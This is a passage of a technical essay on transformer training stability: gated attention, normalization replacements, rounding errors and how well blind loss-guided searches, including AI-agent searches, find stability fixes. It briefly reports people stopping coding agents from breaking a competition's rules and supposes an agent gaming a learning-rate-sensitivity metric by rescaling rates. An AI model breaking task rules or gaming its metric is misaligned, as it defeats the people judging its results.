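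Suppose a text has 128 tokens and all of them except one separator have a logit of 0. The separator's logit must be about 9.4 to reduce the other 127 tokens' combined share of the attention weight to 1%, and about 14 to reduce it to 0.01%. No finite logit reduces it to zero.

The researchers used this explanation to design two fixes. Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly beyond the range 0 to 1 and then cuts off the excess, so small weights become exactly zero. Gated attention lets a head produce almost no output regardless of its attention weights.

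If the explanation is right, clipping at 0 should help and clipping at 1 should not. In BERT, clipping only at 0 reduced the largest activation from 735 to 20. With clipping only at 1, it was 741. The gate also worked well in both BERT and OPT, a family of language models from Meta.

| Model | Perplexity before quantization | Perplexity after quantization | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 4.49 | 1,294 | 735 |
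| BERT, clipped softmax | 4.39 | 4.52 | 21.5 |
| BERT, gated | 4.45 | 4.65 | 39.2 |
| OPT with 125 million parameters, standard | 15.84 | 21.18 | 340 |
| OPT with 125 million parameters, gated | 15.43 | 16.30 | 32.8 |
| OPT with 1.3 billion parameters, standard | 12.13 | 990 | 428 |
| OPT with 1.3 billion parameters, gated | 12.21 | 29.95 | 67.2 |

The explanation is probably incomplete, because clipped softmax hardly helped OPT and the researchers could not explain why. Most of the image model's improvement also came from a simpler change, an ordinary normalization layer near the input, which raised accuracy after quantization from 69.2% to 79.6%. Adding the gate then raised it only to 79.8%.

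This diagnosis went beyond ordinary telemetry by the standards set out earlier. A log of activation sizes would have shown the outliers, but the researchers also examined individual heads to work out what produced them. Their goal was quantization, and they did not test whether the gate prevents divergence.

### Some thirty variants

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite their own ablation of Switch Heads as one reason for the study. In Switch Heads, each token uses a sigmoid gate to select among several value matrices. The benefit persisted when they left only one matrix, so that the gate only scaled the values. Perplexity was then 5.808, compared with 5.870 when each token chose two of eight matrices and 6.026 in the standard model. This suggested that much of the improvement came from the gate itself.

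They then varied the gate's position, its activation function, whether it was headwise or elementwise, whether heads shared it, and whether it was multiplicative or additive. Each version was a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them active per token, trained on 400 billion tokens. For comparison, they also used extra parameters to add heads or experts.

| Change to the model | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
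|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 |
| Four more experts | 400 | 5.964 |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 | 5.953 |
| Elementwise gate on each head's output | 201 | 5.761 |
| Headwise gate on each head's output | 1.6 | 5.792 |
| Elementwise gate shared by all heads | 201 | 5.801 |
| Gate added to the output instead of multiplied | 201 | 5.821 |
| Gate on the values | 25 | 5.820 |
| Gate on the queries | 201 | 5.981 |
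| Gate on the keys | 25 | 6.016 |
| Gate after the output matrix | 100 | 6.017 |

The extra parameters cannot explain the improvement, since the headwise gate adds very few and did much better than adding four experts. Qiu and colleagues use algebra to explain why gates in some positions helped little. Standard attention only takes weighted averages of the values before applying the output matrix, so the value and output matrices act as one linear map with limited capacity. A gate between the two matrices prevents this, but a gate on the keys or after the output matrix doesn't. Normalizing each head's output also prevents it, and this lowered perplexity to 5.847 with almost no new parameters. The argument doesn't require looking inside a trained model.

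The sweep also shows that the earlier diagnosis had led to a nearly optimal design. Bondarenko and colleagues had tested a version with essentially the same form as the sweep's headwise gate, which achieved 88% of the best variant's improvement in perplexity. Of the versions they tested, it also gave the lowest perplexity in their 125-million-parameter OPT models. They found this design without comparing positions, using models of at most 1.3 billion parameters. But the diagnosis alone would not have determined where to put the gate. A gate after the output matrix can also cancel an attention layer's contribution, yet it barely improved perplexity.

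### Fewer spikes and a higher learning rate

The Qwen team discovered from loss curves that the gate made training more stable. They had trained two dense 1.7-billion-parameter models on 3.5 trillion tokens, and the gated one had far fewer loss spikes. This led them to try settings that often cause instability, with 48 layers instead of 28, larger batches and higher learning rates.

In runs of 1 trillion tokens at a learning rate of 0.0053, perplexity was 7.363 for the standard model and 7.101 for the gated one. At 0.008, the standard model diverged, while the gated model reached 7.078. The pattern was similar in runs of 400 billion tokens, where the standard model's perplexity was 7.421 at a learning rate of 0.004 but 9.195 at 0.008. The gated model reached 7.325 at 0.008.

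The team seems to have trained each configuration only once, so the agreement between the two settings matters more than either failure alone. All the gated runs at 0.008 used the elementwise gate, so the evidence for the headwise gate is less direct. Sandwich normalization, a 2021 method that normalizes a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, also worked at 0.008, bringing perplexity down to 7.407 in the shorter runs. QK normalization might have worked too, but the team did not include it in this comparison.

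An ordinary ablation sweep could easily have missed this. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with various changes at a learning rate of 0.0003. Average benchmark accuracy was 48.55% with both a gate and QK normalization and 48.29% for the standard model, a difference within the variation between seeds. QK normalization alone scored 48.82%, so an engineer with these results would have had no reason to keep the gate. The Qwen team used larger models for its main comparison, trained them on about 17 times as many tokens, and chose learning rates at which instability could appear.

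### Attention sinks, measured afterwards

The Qwen team says it took its internal measurements to explain improvements it had already found. It looked at two phenomena other researchers had described. An attention sink is a token, often the first in a text, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. Massive activations are a few entries in a token's vector that are far larger than the rest, much like the outliers in BERT.

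| Version | Perplexity | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 1,053 | 46.7% |
| Elementwise gate | 5.761 | 94 | 4.8% |
| Headwise gate | 5.792 | 98 | 7.3% |
| Elementwise gate shared by all heads | 5.801 | 286 | 30.1% |
| Gate on the values | 5.820 | 125 | 29.7% |
| Elementwise gate restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 892 | 45.1% |

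These numbers fit the 2023 account. A head that can switch off its output no longer needs a place to put unused attention. The elementwise gate averaged only 0.116, so it suppressed most of what the heads produced. Preventing the gate from going below 0.5 largely brought back the sink and the massive activations.

But the gate also lowers the loss in some other way, since the restricted version still achieved almost half the perplexity improvement. Sinks and massive activations are also partly separate. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the shared gate greatly reduced the activations but left 30.1% of attention on the first token.

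The reduction in activations seems robust. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compares gated and standard versions of two other models. In the larger model, which has about a billion parameters, the largest single activation was 17,536 without the gate and 378 with it.

It's much less clear that smaller activations are what makes training stable. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations reduce rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic, but one of their experiments counts against this as the full explanation. They clipped the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers before adding them to the residual stream, at 300 and then at 100, and the model still failed to converge properly at a learning rate of 0.008. They had shown that the gate improves stability, but they concluded that large activations in the residual stream are not the only cause of instability and that the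 root causes need more research.

### Twenty-three months apart

If Qiu and colleagues at Qwen worked independently of the 2023 paper, either route would have been enough to find gated attention. The evidence for independence is mixed. The paper was public, and they call it the work most closely related to theirs, but they don't say whether they read it before or after choosing what to test. But their results with Switch Heads gave them a separate reason to study gates, and they also tested gates on queries and keys, which the earlier diagnosis gives no reason to try.

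Gates were also common enough that the Qwen team hardly needed a diagnosis to think of one. Recurrent networks had used them since 1997. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model from 2021, multiplied the output of its attention heads by a sigmoid gate. In March 2025, two months before the Qwen paper, the Forgetting Transformer applied a gate to the output of softmax attention in a language model and improved the model's performance. A sweep of attention designs in 2025 would probably have included this gate even if nobody at Qualcomm had studied outliers.

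The 23 months therefore do not measure how much time the diagnosis saved. The diagnosis produced a good design early, but there is little sign that anyone used that design to stabilize large language models before 2025. QK normalization took 28 months to be recognized as a stability fix, and its inventors had no failing run to fix either.

The results from 2023 also gave developers of large models little reason to try the gate. It slightly worsened the perplexity of the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model before quantization, and Bondarenko and colleagues warned that the small improvements elsewhere might not generalize. A few runs of small models at high learning rates, like those of Wortsman and colleagues that year, might have revealed the gate's effect on stability much sooner, but Bondarenko and colleagues were studying 8-bit quantization, and their paper didn't suggest such a test.

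### Who uses the gate, and why

The Qwen team adopted its own result quickly. The published version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* reports that the Qwen3-Next models use elementwise or headwise gates on the attention output, the kind that worked best in the sweep. In Qwen3-Next, 12 of the 48 layers use gated attention and the other 36 use a recurrent design. Raschka describes the same three-to-one pattern in its successor, Qwen3.5. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025. The award committee expected wide adoption because the change is easy to make and the evidence is extensive, and noted that such a study requires industrial-scale computing.

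Arcee AI's Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model, has an elementwise gate in all 60 of its attention layers. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, credit the Qwen paper for the configuration and give fewer loss spikes as a key reason for using it. The final run had no loss spikes in 17 trillion tokens, but this is weak evidence for the gate because the model also has QK normalization and a form of sandwich normalization. The team also cites the Qwen paper's findings on attention sinks, large activations and long texts, so the internal measurements may also have influenced the choice.

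StepFun, a Chinese company, relied more on reasoning about how attention works. Most layers in its 196-billion-parameter model attend only to the latest 512 tokens. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) explains that such a layer has nowhere to put unused attention when those tokens contain nothing useful. This reasoning led the team to consider two remedies, a headwise gate and a learned sink that absorbs the unused attention. The team chose between them by benchmark scores in a 100-billion-parameter model, where the gate averaged 64.4 and the sink 62.5.

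Xiaomi chose the learned sink. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) follows OpenAI's open model gpt-oss in adding one learned term to the denominator of each head's softmax. This term acts as a simple gate. If S is the sum of the exponentials of the logits and b is the learned number, adding eᵇ to the denominator multiplies every attention weight by S/(S + eᵇ). *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this factor equals σ(log S − b). With the logits 1, 2 and 0 from the earlier example, S is 11.11, so setting b to 3 shrinks the head's output to about 36% of its original size. The gate in Qwen's models is more flexible because it depends on the token's whole vector. Still, engineers can arrive at a form of gated attention by modifying the softmax, without having a gate in mind.

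### Where the diagnosis mattered

Bondarenko and colleagues would probably not have proposed the gate without examining individual attention heads. But AlphaFold 2 already had such a gate, so its invention did not depend on their work. Their diagnosis led them to bring the idea to language models about two years before the Forgetting Transformer and the Qwen sweep, though this had little visible effect on training stability in the meantime.

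The Qwen team needed only training outcomes to recognize the gate as a stability fix. They saw fewer loss spikes, raised the learning rate, and found that the standard model diverged while the gated one did not. If the team chose its variants independently of the 2023 paper, they would have found the fix just as soon without any internal diagnostics. If that paper led them to try the gate, the lack of diagnostics would probably have delayed the discovery by a few months at most, because many other designs used gates by then.

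Adoption would also have happened at about the same time. Lower perplexity and fewer loss spikes were reason enough for Qwen and Arcee to use the gate. StepFun's case is less certain because its team started from the idea of unused attention, which came from research on attention sinks. Without that idea, the team might have tried the gate later, but the Qwen team's published results would still have given it a reason to try.

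## What searches guided only by the loss have found and missed

Researchers selected the router z-loss and the Qwen team's gate by outcomes alone, but they also chose what to test. In more automated searches, a program makes that choice too, so these searches better show what blind search can do. But most of them aimed to lower the loss for a given amount of computation, and they started from models that already trained without trouble. They are therefore better evidence about improvements in general than about stability fixes.

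### Random mutation at Google

An early example is *Primer* (2021), in which So, Mańke and colleagues ran an evolutionary search over language models. Their program represented a transformer as a list of elementary operations, changed the list at random, trained small models with these changes, and then made further changes to the better ones. Most of the benefit came from squaring the output of the activation function in the feed-forward layers and from adding a small convolution, which mixes information from neighboring tokens, after the layers that produce queries, keys and values. With 500 million parameters, the new model needed about a quarter of the training computation of the standard design.

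This search was unusually blind because its mutations were random and did not draw on the research literature. It shows that a search can find useful changes without a diagnosis, given enough computation. It did not produce query-key (QK) normalization or an attention gate, but that is only weak evidence that blind search can't find them. In a small model that trains normally, a change that prevents failures lowers the loss only if it also helps in some other way.

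### Autoresearch and the missing multiplier

In March 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy used an AI agent to improve nanochat, his open project for training small language models cheaply. His method, autoresearch, repeats a simple loop, which *Karpathy's Autoresearch* sets out step by step:

1. The agent edits the training script and saves the new version.
2. The script trains a model for five minutes.
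3. The agent reads one number from the log, the loss on held-out text. If the run crashed, it looks at the end of the log and may try to repair the code.
4. If the loss improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

*How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* (2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments over two days and found about 20 improvements. Karpathy gives his own account in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which ranks versions of the code by the time they need to match GPT-2 on 22 evaluations. The agent's changes, found on a 12-layer model, also worked on a 24-layer model and cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on eight processors.

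The overall gain is probably real, but the individual changes are less certain. Seven identical runs of the previous version scored between 0.251 and 0.268, and three fell short of GPT-2's 0.2565, so a single comparison of scores could easily mislead. Karpathy therefore ran the new version five times. It averaged 0.269, compared with 0.257 before, despite training on fewer tokens per parameter (8.7 instead of 9.5). These runs tested the changes only as a set. The agent chose them by the loss, which is less noisy than the score, but anyone who tries 700 changes and keeps those that look better will keep some that were merely lucky.

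One of the improvements was adding a multiplier to QK normalization. Nanochat normalized its queries and keys without any learned parameters, and the agent found that the lack of a multiplier had made attention too diffuse. Without one, the logits of a head whose queries and keys have 128 entries cannot exceed about 11.3. If one token in a text of 2,048 tokens has a logit of half that, about 5.7, and the others have a logit of 0, it gets only 12% of the attention. Multiplying all the logits by 1.5 raises its share to 70%.

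Henry and colleagues had included a learned multiplier in their original 2020 formula for essentially this reason, so the agent restored part of a published method that a skilled engineer had left out. Its other findings were similar. A set of learned vectors that feed into the values had no regularization, the attention window was too narrow, and several optimizer settings were poorly tuned. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), Karpathy judged the improvements to be real but not groundbreaking research.

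Critics object that a conventional program for tuning numerical settings would have found most of these changes faster. This seems right for settings such as the optimizer's, but such a program can tune only settings that someone has listed in advance, and nobody had listed a multiplier that wasn't in the code.

### Ten thousand runs on an optimizer

Two months later, the company Prime Intellect tried a much larger search, described in its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). For two weeks, two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, worked on a public competition to train a 124-million-parameter model to a target loss in as few steps as possible. Contestants can change the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the initialization and some related settings, but not the architecture or the data. The agents made about 10,000 runs, which took about 14,000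 hours on H200 processors. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

| Stage | What the agents could build on | Best result, Codex | Best result, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, before the agents exchanged ideas | Public code and papers | 3,296 steps | 3,100 steps |
| Novelty run | Only ideas that passed a novelty check | No improvement | No improvement |
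| Second run | Their earlier results and ideas | 3,037 steps | 3,040 steps |
| Third run | The same, plus newer human entries | 2,950 steps | 2,930 steps |

The novelty run, in which the agents had to propose optimizer ideas that did more than recombine public work, is the most informative for the counterfactual. None of those ideas beat the baseline. The agents did well when they could borrow ideas. Codex improved from 3,296 to 3,205 steps after the two agents exchanged their best ideas during the first run. Claude Code's final version relied heavily on Contra-Muon, a modification of the Muon optimizer that a human contestant had published during the competition. Claude Code found Contra-Muon only because it stopped working and the team had to restart it, after which it looked at the latest public code.

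The search also had flaws that would lead any blind searcher to discard good ideas. The agents sometimes tested a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate, and Codex stopped some runs before the learning rate had decayed, although much of the improvement often appears during the decay. Prime Intellect's team suspects that some of the rejected methods deserved a longer trial. The agents also kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When the team had Claude Code remove components one at a time and retune some settings, the result improved by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human entry.

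Codex tried NorMuon and MuonEq about 74 hours apart, even though the two ideas are closely related. NorMuon rescales the rows of each weight update after Muon's main calculation, and MuonEq normalizes before it. Understanding why one of them helps would presumably have suggested the other sooner, although that understanding could come from the mathematics of the optimizer as well as from measurements.

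The agents were not fully autonomous either. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to stop an agent from breaking the rules or focusing too narrowly on one method. In one early intervention, they told the agents to keep improving on each new record, because the agents had been aiming only to beat 3,500 steps.

### How blind were the agents?

The two agent searches were blind in how they judged candidates. Karpathy's loop keeps or discards a change based on one loss value. The agent can edit the training script, so it could print attention entropy or activation norms, but the rule for keeping a change would not use them. The remark that attention was too diffuse might reflect a measurement, an inspection of the formula, or an explanation made after the loss improved.

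Prime Intellect published its run logs and the agents' notes. Its account of how ideas became experiments mentions proposed code changes, earlier entries, papers and the agents' own results, but no example of an agent examining activations or attention weights. Some of the borrowed optimizers use internal quantities, but only automatically, as Adam does.

However, the agents' choice of candidates was far from blind. The training data of a language model from 2025 or 2026 probably includes many discussions of attention logits, z-loss and attention sinks. Karpathy has said that in a second round he told his agent to look for ideas in the code of the speedrun, the wider competition to which Prime Intellect's task belongs. The agent returned with new architectural components as well as tuned settings, and the time fell further, to 1.65 hours.

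The starting code also contained fixes that came from earlier diagnosis. Nanochat already had QK normalization, and human contestants had added it to the speedrun early on. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a sigmoid gate on each attention head in the speedrun code and explains that attention has no built-in way to do nothing. The same reasoning led Bondarenko and colleagues to gated attention. An agent that starts from the speedrun code cannot discover the gate because it is already there, so we can't tell from the agent's success whether it would have found the gate itself.

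Small scale also limits these searches. A five-minute run can't reveal a failure like Marin's, which appeared after trillions of tokens, and a 124-million-parameter model at a normal learning rate has little need for most stability fixes. An agent could even remove a fix, see a slightly lower loss, and keep the less stable version. A fairer test would start from a model without QK normalization or z-loss, raise the learning rate until runs fail, and give the agent no access to work published after 2019. Nobody seems to have tried this. The agent would need a language model trained only on text from 2019 or earlier, which might not be capable enough for the task.

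### Dynamic Tanh and Derf

Two papers on replacing normalization layers, which engineers had long considered nearly indispensable for stable training, are a better-matched comparison. One began with plots of a network's internals and the other with a search.

In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted each input to the normalization layers against its output in three trained networks, one for images, one for speech and one for image generation. The points formed nearly straight lines in the early layers and an S-shaped curve, much like tanh, in deeper ones.

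The curve was surprising because LayerNorm applies a linear operation to each token's vector, shifting and rescaling its entries. The curve arises because the divisor, the standard deviation of those entries, differs between tokens. For example, if two tokens' entries both average 0 but have standard deviations of 1 and 20, an entry of 2 in the first token stays at 2, and an entry of 40 in the second also becomes 2. Across all tokens, the layer keeps ordinary values roughly in proportion and compresses the extreme ones.

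Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced each normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh,

γ · tanh(αx) + β

where α is a single learned number and γ and β are learned for each entry of the vector. It needs no averages or standard deviations. In language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the final training loss was within 0.01 of the loss with ordinary normalization. The compression was essential. Without the tanh, an image model reached 61% accuracy and then diverged, whereas the version with tanh reached 82.5%.

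Nine months later, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for a better function in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*. They first used training outcomes to find which properties such a function needs. Training failed when they shifted a function by 2 in either direction or gave it a flat region between −3 and 3. It also failed with functions that grew too quickly, although an unbounded function could work if it grew slowly. Models using functions that rise and then fall trained stably but were less accurate. The team then tested functions that were centered near zero, bounded, responsive near zero, and always rising or always falling.

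| Function in place of LayerNorm | Image classification accuracy | Image generation error (FID, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (LayerNorm itself) | 82.3% | 45.91 |
| erf | 82.8% | 43.94 |
| tanh | 82.6% | 45.48 |
| Clipping to between −1 and 1 | 82.3% | 45.49 |
| arctan | 82.4% | 46.62 |
| x³/(\|x\|³ + 1) | 81.4% | 49.16 |

The best-performing function was erf, which is S-shaped and related to the bell curve, and the team called the resulting layer Derf. In a 124-million-parameter language model, Derf matched LayerNorm's validation loss of 2.94, while Dynamic Tanh reached 2.97.

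The search found a better function than the one the plots had suggested, and the plots gave no reason to prefer erf to tanh. But the search stayed near a known solution. Two of the people behind Dynamic Tanh also worked on Derf, and the four properties describe functions that resemble tanh. The diagnosis had already shown that a simple function of each number could replace normalization.

A blind search could in principle have found this too. Clipping is one of the first things an engineer might try, and with a learned scale and shift it does as well as LayerNorm in image classification. It was more likely missed because few people thought of replacing normalization this way. Earlier attempts to remove normalization relied on careful initialization or constraints on the weights. The idea went unpublished for about nine years after LayerNorm appeared in 2016, probably partly because there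 was no urgent problem to solve.

The results of a blind search also depend heavily on the measure it uses. When Chen and colleagues measured the loss on the training data after training, both replacements did slightly worse than normalization in every model they tested, even where they did better on new data. A search guided by training loss would have rejected them. The gap between the two measures might be smaller for language models trained with little repeated text.

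### A rounding error

Some fixes are hard to find by search because they change nothing in exact arithmetic. Haiquan Qiu and Quanming Yao describe one in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025), for a long-standing problem in which a GPT-2 model's loss suddenly explodes during training with FlashAttention in bfloat16.

Researchers narrowed down the cause of the instability by computing different parts of attention in higher precision and checking which changes kept the run stable. This resembled an ablation sweep. They then examined the computed values and found rounding errors biased in one direction.

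The bias comes from a routine step in the softmax. To avoid huge exponentials, the program subtracts the largest logit in each row from every logit in that row, so the largest one becomes e⁰ = 1. If two tokens tie for the largest logit, both get exactly 1, and the program adds their values unscaled. For example, the values −2.265625 and −2.25 sum to −4.515625, which is exactly halfway between the neighboring bfloat16 numbers −4.5 and −4.53125. A tiny negative contribution from any other token makes the sum round to −4.53125. If most values in that position are negative, these rounding errors tend to go in the same direction.

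These rounding errors had a consistent sign, and the updates they affected had a similar structure from step to step. The distortion therefore built up in the weights until the loss exploded, whereas random rounding errors mostly cancel out over many steps.

When there is a tie, Qiu and Yao's remedy adjusts the number that the program subtracts so that every exponential is below 1. The products then have more digits, and exact halfway cases no longer arise systematically. This made training stable without changing the attention weights, apart from rounding.

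A search over architectures or training settings would probably miss the change, since it has no effect in theory and nobody would have a reason to list it as a candidate. An AI agent that can rewrite the attention code might find it by chance, but only among a vast number of other edits that also appear to do nothing.

A blind search could still have found a way to avoid the collapse. Swapping FlashAttention for the standard implementation locates the fault, and a team could then keep the standard version or use higher precision, though either would slow training. Methods that limit the logits, such as QK-Clip, can also prevent this kind of low-precision collapse. So the diagnosis was probably necessary for this particular fix, at least for some years, but much less necessary for getting a stable run.

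### Cheaper search and cheaper diagnosis

AI agents reduce the resources both methods need, though probably not equally. In a search, an agent can replace the people who write each variant but not the computers that train it. Prime Intellect's search still used about 1.4 processor-hours per run on a very small model. A diagnosis often needs only one failing run and perhaps a healthy one for comparison. Much of the effort goes into adding measurements to the code, deciding what to look at and interpreting the results, all of which an agent might take over. Agents could therefore make diagnosis more attractive relative to search for models so large that each trial takes a lot of compute, but they may favor search for small models, where trials take little.

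Current evidence on how well agents do this work is indirect. One source is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how the company's researchers use coding agents. OpenAI estimates that between August and mid-October agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. They succeeded in 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. On research tasks of all kinds that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI cautions that part of this rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers give to agents rather than greater ability.

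Judging by the 79% figure, agents can already do much of the monitoring. But noticing that a run is in trouble is easier than explaining why, and an agent can monitor a run using only the loss. It's unclear how many of these tasks involved internal measurements or ended in a diagnosis.

Agents have a clearer advantage when there is a single number to improve. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment by the AI evaluation organization METR, participants tried to make a training script run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Assessments of less structured research are more negative. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives an early answer of no, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that even the best agents do poorly on such tasks. Diagnosing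 an unfamiliar failure is closer to open-ended research, since nobody can say in advance which measurement will matter.

Agents can also diagnose problems without looking at activations. In the speedrun, an AI system called Station found that the compiled code ignored one setting, a bug that human contestants had missed for months. A search that varied this setting would have shown only that it made no difference, and an engineer might have concluded that it was unimportant.

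## Estimating how much time and compute diagnostics saved

Without internal measurements, a team looking for a stability fix has to do more training runs and think of the right ones to try. The extra runs take fairly little compute. The length of the delay is uncertain mainly because it's hard to know how long teams would have taken to think of the right runs.

### How many runs a fix needs

If a third of runs diverge, as in Zoph and colleagues' test of the router z-loss, three runs with different seeds will all stay stable with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%, even if the change being tested does nothing. It takes eight runs to bring this probability below 5%. If only one run in twenty diverges, it takes 59.

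A team can save runs by dropping a change the first time it fails. The table shows how many runs it takes to test 30 changes this way when one of them prevents divergence completely and the other 29 do nothing.

| Untreated runs that diverge | Clean runs needed | Average runs spent on a useless change | Total for 30 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 19 | About 610 |
| 1 in 3 | 8 | 2.9 | About 92 |
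| All | 1 | 1 | 30 |

In the first two rows, about one useless change would survive by luck, so the team would have to test the survivors again. The rule also discards partial fixes. To show that a change cuts the failure rate from a third to a sixth, a team needs about 45 runs with the change, even if it already knows the exact failure rate without it.

The last row shows how much a blind search gains if the untreated model fails every time.

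### What a continuous measurement adds

Divergence is a yes-or-no result, so each run provides little information. The largest attention logit is a number, and it can differ a lot between two runs even when neither diverges. Suppose it typically varies between seeds by a factor of about 1.5, and a change halves it. Five runs with the change and five without would detect the difference about four times in five, with a 5% risk of a false positive. The runs can also be short. In the 2023 study of small-scale instabilities, Wortsman and colleagues read the logit at step 2,000 of 100,000. Ten runs of that length take a fifth of the computation of one full run.

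This works only if the logit is a good stand-in for failure. The threshold of 4,000 that Zhang and colleagues found for high learning rates is an imperfect guide, since some stable runs also exceeded it and the runs that failed because of noisy data never did.

A lower logit also doesn't show that a fix is worth having. Query-key (QK) normalization and soft-capping limit the logits by construction, so a team still has to train models to see whether the loss improves. Measuring logits probably saves the most by shortening the list of candidates. If a team that sees huge logits tests 3 changes instead of 30, and a third of untreated runs fail, it needs about 14 runs instead of 92.

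### Small models at high learning rates

Wortsman and colleagues wanted to study the instabilities of large transformers without using the compute needed to train them, so they trained small models similar to GPT-2. Each model trained for 100,000 steps, with 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step, or 13.1 billion tokens per model. When they raised the learning rate far enough, the small models failed in the same ways as the large ones. Attention logits exploded as they had in Google's image model, and QK normalization prevented this. Output logits drifted as they reportedly had in PaLM, even in a model with 2.4 million parameters, and z-loss prevented that.

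Without QK normalization, training failed at lower learning rates as models grew. With it, a 1.2-billion-parameter model reached a low loss at a learning rate of 0.3, a thousand times the lowest rate in the study.

To compare models and fixes, the team introduced learning-rate sensitivity. They trained each model at seven rates: 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. If ℓ(η) is the final validation loss at learning rate η, ℓ* is the lowest of these losses, and ℓ₀ is the loss before training, then

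sensitivity = average over η of [min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*]

The minimum keeps a diverged run from counting as worse than an untrained model. An untrained model that gives equal probability to each of the 32,101 tokens in the study's vocabulary has a loss of log 32,101 ≈ 10.4. Here is a hypothetical model with and without a fix:

| Learning rate | Loss without the fix | Loss with the fix |
|---|---|---|
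| 0.0003 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.001 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.003 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.03 | Diverged (10.4) | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | Diverged (10.4) | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | Diverged (10.4) | 3.7 |
| **Sensitivity** | **3.1** | **0.11** |

At the best learning rate, the two versions perform equally well. In the real results, the curves with and without QK normalization were likewise indistinguishable up to a critical rate. An engineer who tuned the learning rate and compared only the best losses would see no reason to keep the fix, though its benefit would be obvious from the results at all seven rates.

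Learning-rate sensitivity is calculated from the loss alone, so it is a good tool for blind search. The team used it to judge several other changes by outcomes alone. A longer warm-up reduced sensitivity, and so did weight decay that doesn't scale with the learning rate. Adding layers increased sensitivity faster than widening them. The µParam method kept the best learning rate constant as models grew but didn't remove the need for QK normalization. Normalizing each head separately worked slightly better than normalizing across the whole layer, which is the choice the Intern-NCP Team's diagnosis supported in 2026.

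An AI agent told only to minimize learning-rate sensitivity might divide every learning rate by ten, because merely rescaling the rate can lower sensitivity without making training more robust. A model that predicts at random at every rate also has a sensitivity of zero. Wortsman and colleagues therefore advise reading the measure together with the full curves of loss against learning rate.

According to the paper's list of contributions, Justin Gilmer proposed the test, which plots loss against learning rate for different model sizes, and ran the first experiments that reproduced logit growth in small models. Gilmer is also one of the three people Google credits with QK normalization. So the best test for a blind search may have come from diagnosing the failure. But raising the learning rate is an obvious way to make training fail, and earlier that year Zhai and colleagues had caused failures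 by doubling it.

### Predicting a failure from the logits

A small model at an extreme learning rate may fail for a different reason than a large model at a normal one. The main evidence linking the two failures was that, in models of every size, runs whose largest attention logit passed about 10,000 diverged. To test the effect of large logits directly, Wortsman and colleagues forced the largest logit in a 10-million-parameter model to approximately a chosen value. The loss got worse at around 1,000, and at 10,000 the model did worse than one with no attention or feed-forward layers.

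They also used the logits to predict a failure. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to the largest first-layer logit at step 2,000 as a function of model size. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve crossed 10,000 at 4.8 billion parameters, the next size they planned to consider. They trained a model of that size without QK normalization. It diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

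The loss alone would have supported a vaguer prediction. An engineer could have extended the downward trend in the highest safe learning rate as models grew, but neighboring rates in the sweep differ by a factor of about three, so the estimate would have been coarse. The loss of a model that trains well at 0.01 also gives little sign that the next larger model will be unstable at that rate. The logits rise gradually toward the threshold, so a few smaller models were enough for the prediction. Still, this was one successful prediction, and the lower figure from Zhang and colleagues suggests that the threshold depends on the setup.

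The team then looked for other quantities with worrying trends and found one in the optimizer. AdamW divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient plus a small constant ε, which is 10⁻⁸ by default. For steady gradients of about 10⁻⁶, ε shrinks the step by only 1%. At 10⁻⁸ it halves the step, and at 10⁻⁹ it removes about 91% of it. Gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, and at the largest scale they were close to 10⁻⁸. They probably shrank because the vectors entering the last normalization layer grew, and that layer scales the gradient by the inverse of their size.

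In a 4.8-billion-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.3, lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge. This is the study's best example of a problem that can be found by inspection but that a low-compute sweep would probably miss. Any list of optimizer settings includes ε, but the problem was most apparent in larger models and at higher learning rates, so a sweep on small models might have shown no benefit from changing it. It is less clear how much the change would help at ordinary learning rates.

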